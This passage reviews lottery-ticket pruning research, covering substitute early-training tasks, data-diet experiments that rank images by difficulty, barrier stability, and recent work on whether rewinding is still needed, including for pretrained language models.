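| Substitute for the first 500 iterations | Effect on the pruned network |
|---|---|
| Random labels, up to 10 epochs | no better than the initialization, and worse with longer training |
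| Predicting how far each image has been turned, 40 epochs | trains well |
| Blurred images with correct labels, 40 epochs | trains well |
| Turned and blurred images together | no better than the initialization |

The rotation task turns each photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains the network to identify the angle, so it needs no labels. The early phase can therefore do without the labels of the final task, though rotation training took 32 times as long as the 500 ordinary iterations (1.25 epochs) it replaced. Training on wrong labels is worse than training without labels. The combined task did work for VGG-13, so networks differ in how much information they need.

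In some of Achille and colleagues' experiments, forty epochs of training on blurred images did lasting harm. Here the network was then trained as if from the beginning, presumably with the learning rate reset to its starting value, and Pawlak found that such a reset repairs most of the damage.

The substitute tasks worked only on the full network. Training an already pruned network on the rotation task did not help, and it lowered the accuracy of a pruned network that had been rewound to iteration 500.

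In *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet*, Paul, Larsen and colleagues (2022) varied the training examples within the same task. They first measured how many steps of ordinary training gave a good starting point. It took 400 steps for CIFAR-10 and 800 for both CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, a larger set of similar photographs. They then tried to reach a good starting point with less data or fewer steps.

On CIFAR-100, training on a random subset of about 4% of the images gave a starting point at least as good as training on the full set for the same number of steps. The early phase therefore depends little on variety in the data, and repeating a small set of images can work better than showing new ones.

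To rank the images by difficulty, the researchers measured how far the network's predicted probabilities lie from the correct answer:

difficulty = average length of (predicted probabilities − correct answer)

The correct answer is a list with 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere. With three classes, a prediction of 90%, 5% and 5% for an image of the first class scores 0.12, and a prediction of 20%, 70% and 10% scores 1.07. The score is an average over ten networks.

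Early training on only the easiest images gave a good starting point in half the usual number of steps. Training on the hardest images worked poorly, and on CIFAR-10 it was little better than no early training, although earlier work had found these images crucial to a full network's final accuracy. When half the labels were random, early training on all the data did not help, but training on the easiest images still worked because this selection excludes mislabelled images, which score as hard.

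This saves no time in practice. Scoring the CIFAR-10 images required training ten networks for 7,800 iterations each, in total more than a complete training run, to save 200 steps. But the experiment does show that in the early phase, networks mostly learn what is common and easy in the data.

Paul and colleagues also measured barriers in the full network and found that it was still unstable to SGD noise at the earliest good rewinding step, so a good starting point doesn't require a stable full network. But the average barrier between the full network's copies predicted the accuracy of the later pruned network better than the full network's own accuracy at that step did. Training on easy images for half the usual number of steps lowered the barriers about as much as training on all the images for the usual number. The relationship between stability and successful pruning therefore seems gradual,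 with no threshold, though each point in this comparison comes from a single run.

### Whether rewinding is still needed

Recent work on pruning still takes an early checkpoint as the default for larger networks, as the background section of *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) does. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) objects to the computation that repeated training requires and searches for the mask directly, adjusting it until the pruned network's outputs resemble those of the full one. This replaces the many rounds of pruning, but it still looks for subnetworks at a checkpoint near initialization, after a little training.

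The advantage of particular starting values also varies between networks. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) tests networks that learn a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. In ResNet-18 and VGG-11, redrawing the weights, or shuffling the mask within each layer, gave accuracy comparable to the winning ticket's. In a small vision transformer, both did much worse than the winning ticket.

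*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) studies toy networks in which each learned feature appears as a recognizable pattern of signs in the weights. After pruning and rewinding, but before retraining, places that would later hold a finished pattern were often only one sign away from it. Other places started further off and improved much more slowly. Retraining mostly completed patterns that were already there. This fits the evidence from ImageNet networks that signs settle early, though nobody has found such readable patterns in networks of that size.

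Large language models may not need rewinding, because engineers usually prune or fine-tune them after pretraining. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos suggested in 2020 that suitable pretraining could make rewinding unnecessary, since their substitute tasks worked without the final labels. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) offers some support. It found that a random subset of a pretrained model's parameters is enough for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, if the subset is large enough. In image classifiers, however, earlier work found that random subnetworks did worse than winning tickets.

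The two cases are not directly comparable, because reinforcement learning starts from a model that already has most of its abilities. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained models are not always stable in fine-tuning, so whether a mask from one fine-tuning run would suit another may depend on the task. A branching experiment on the pruned model would test this.
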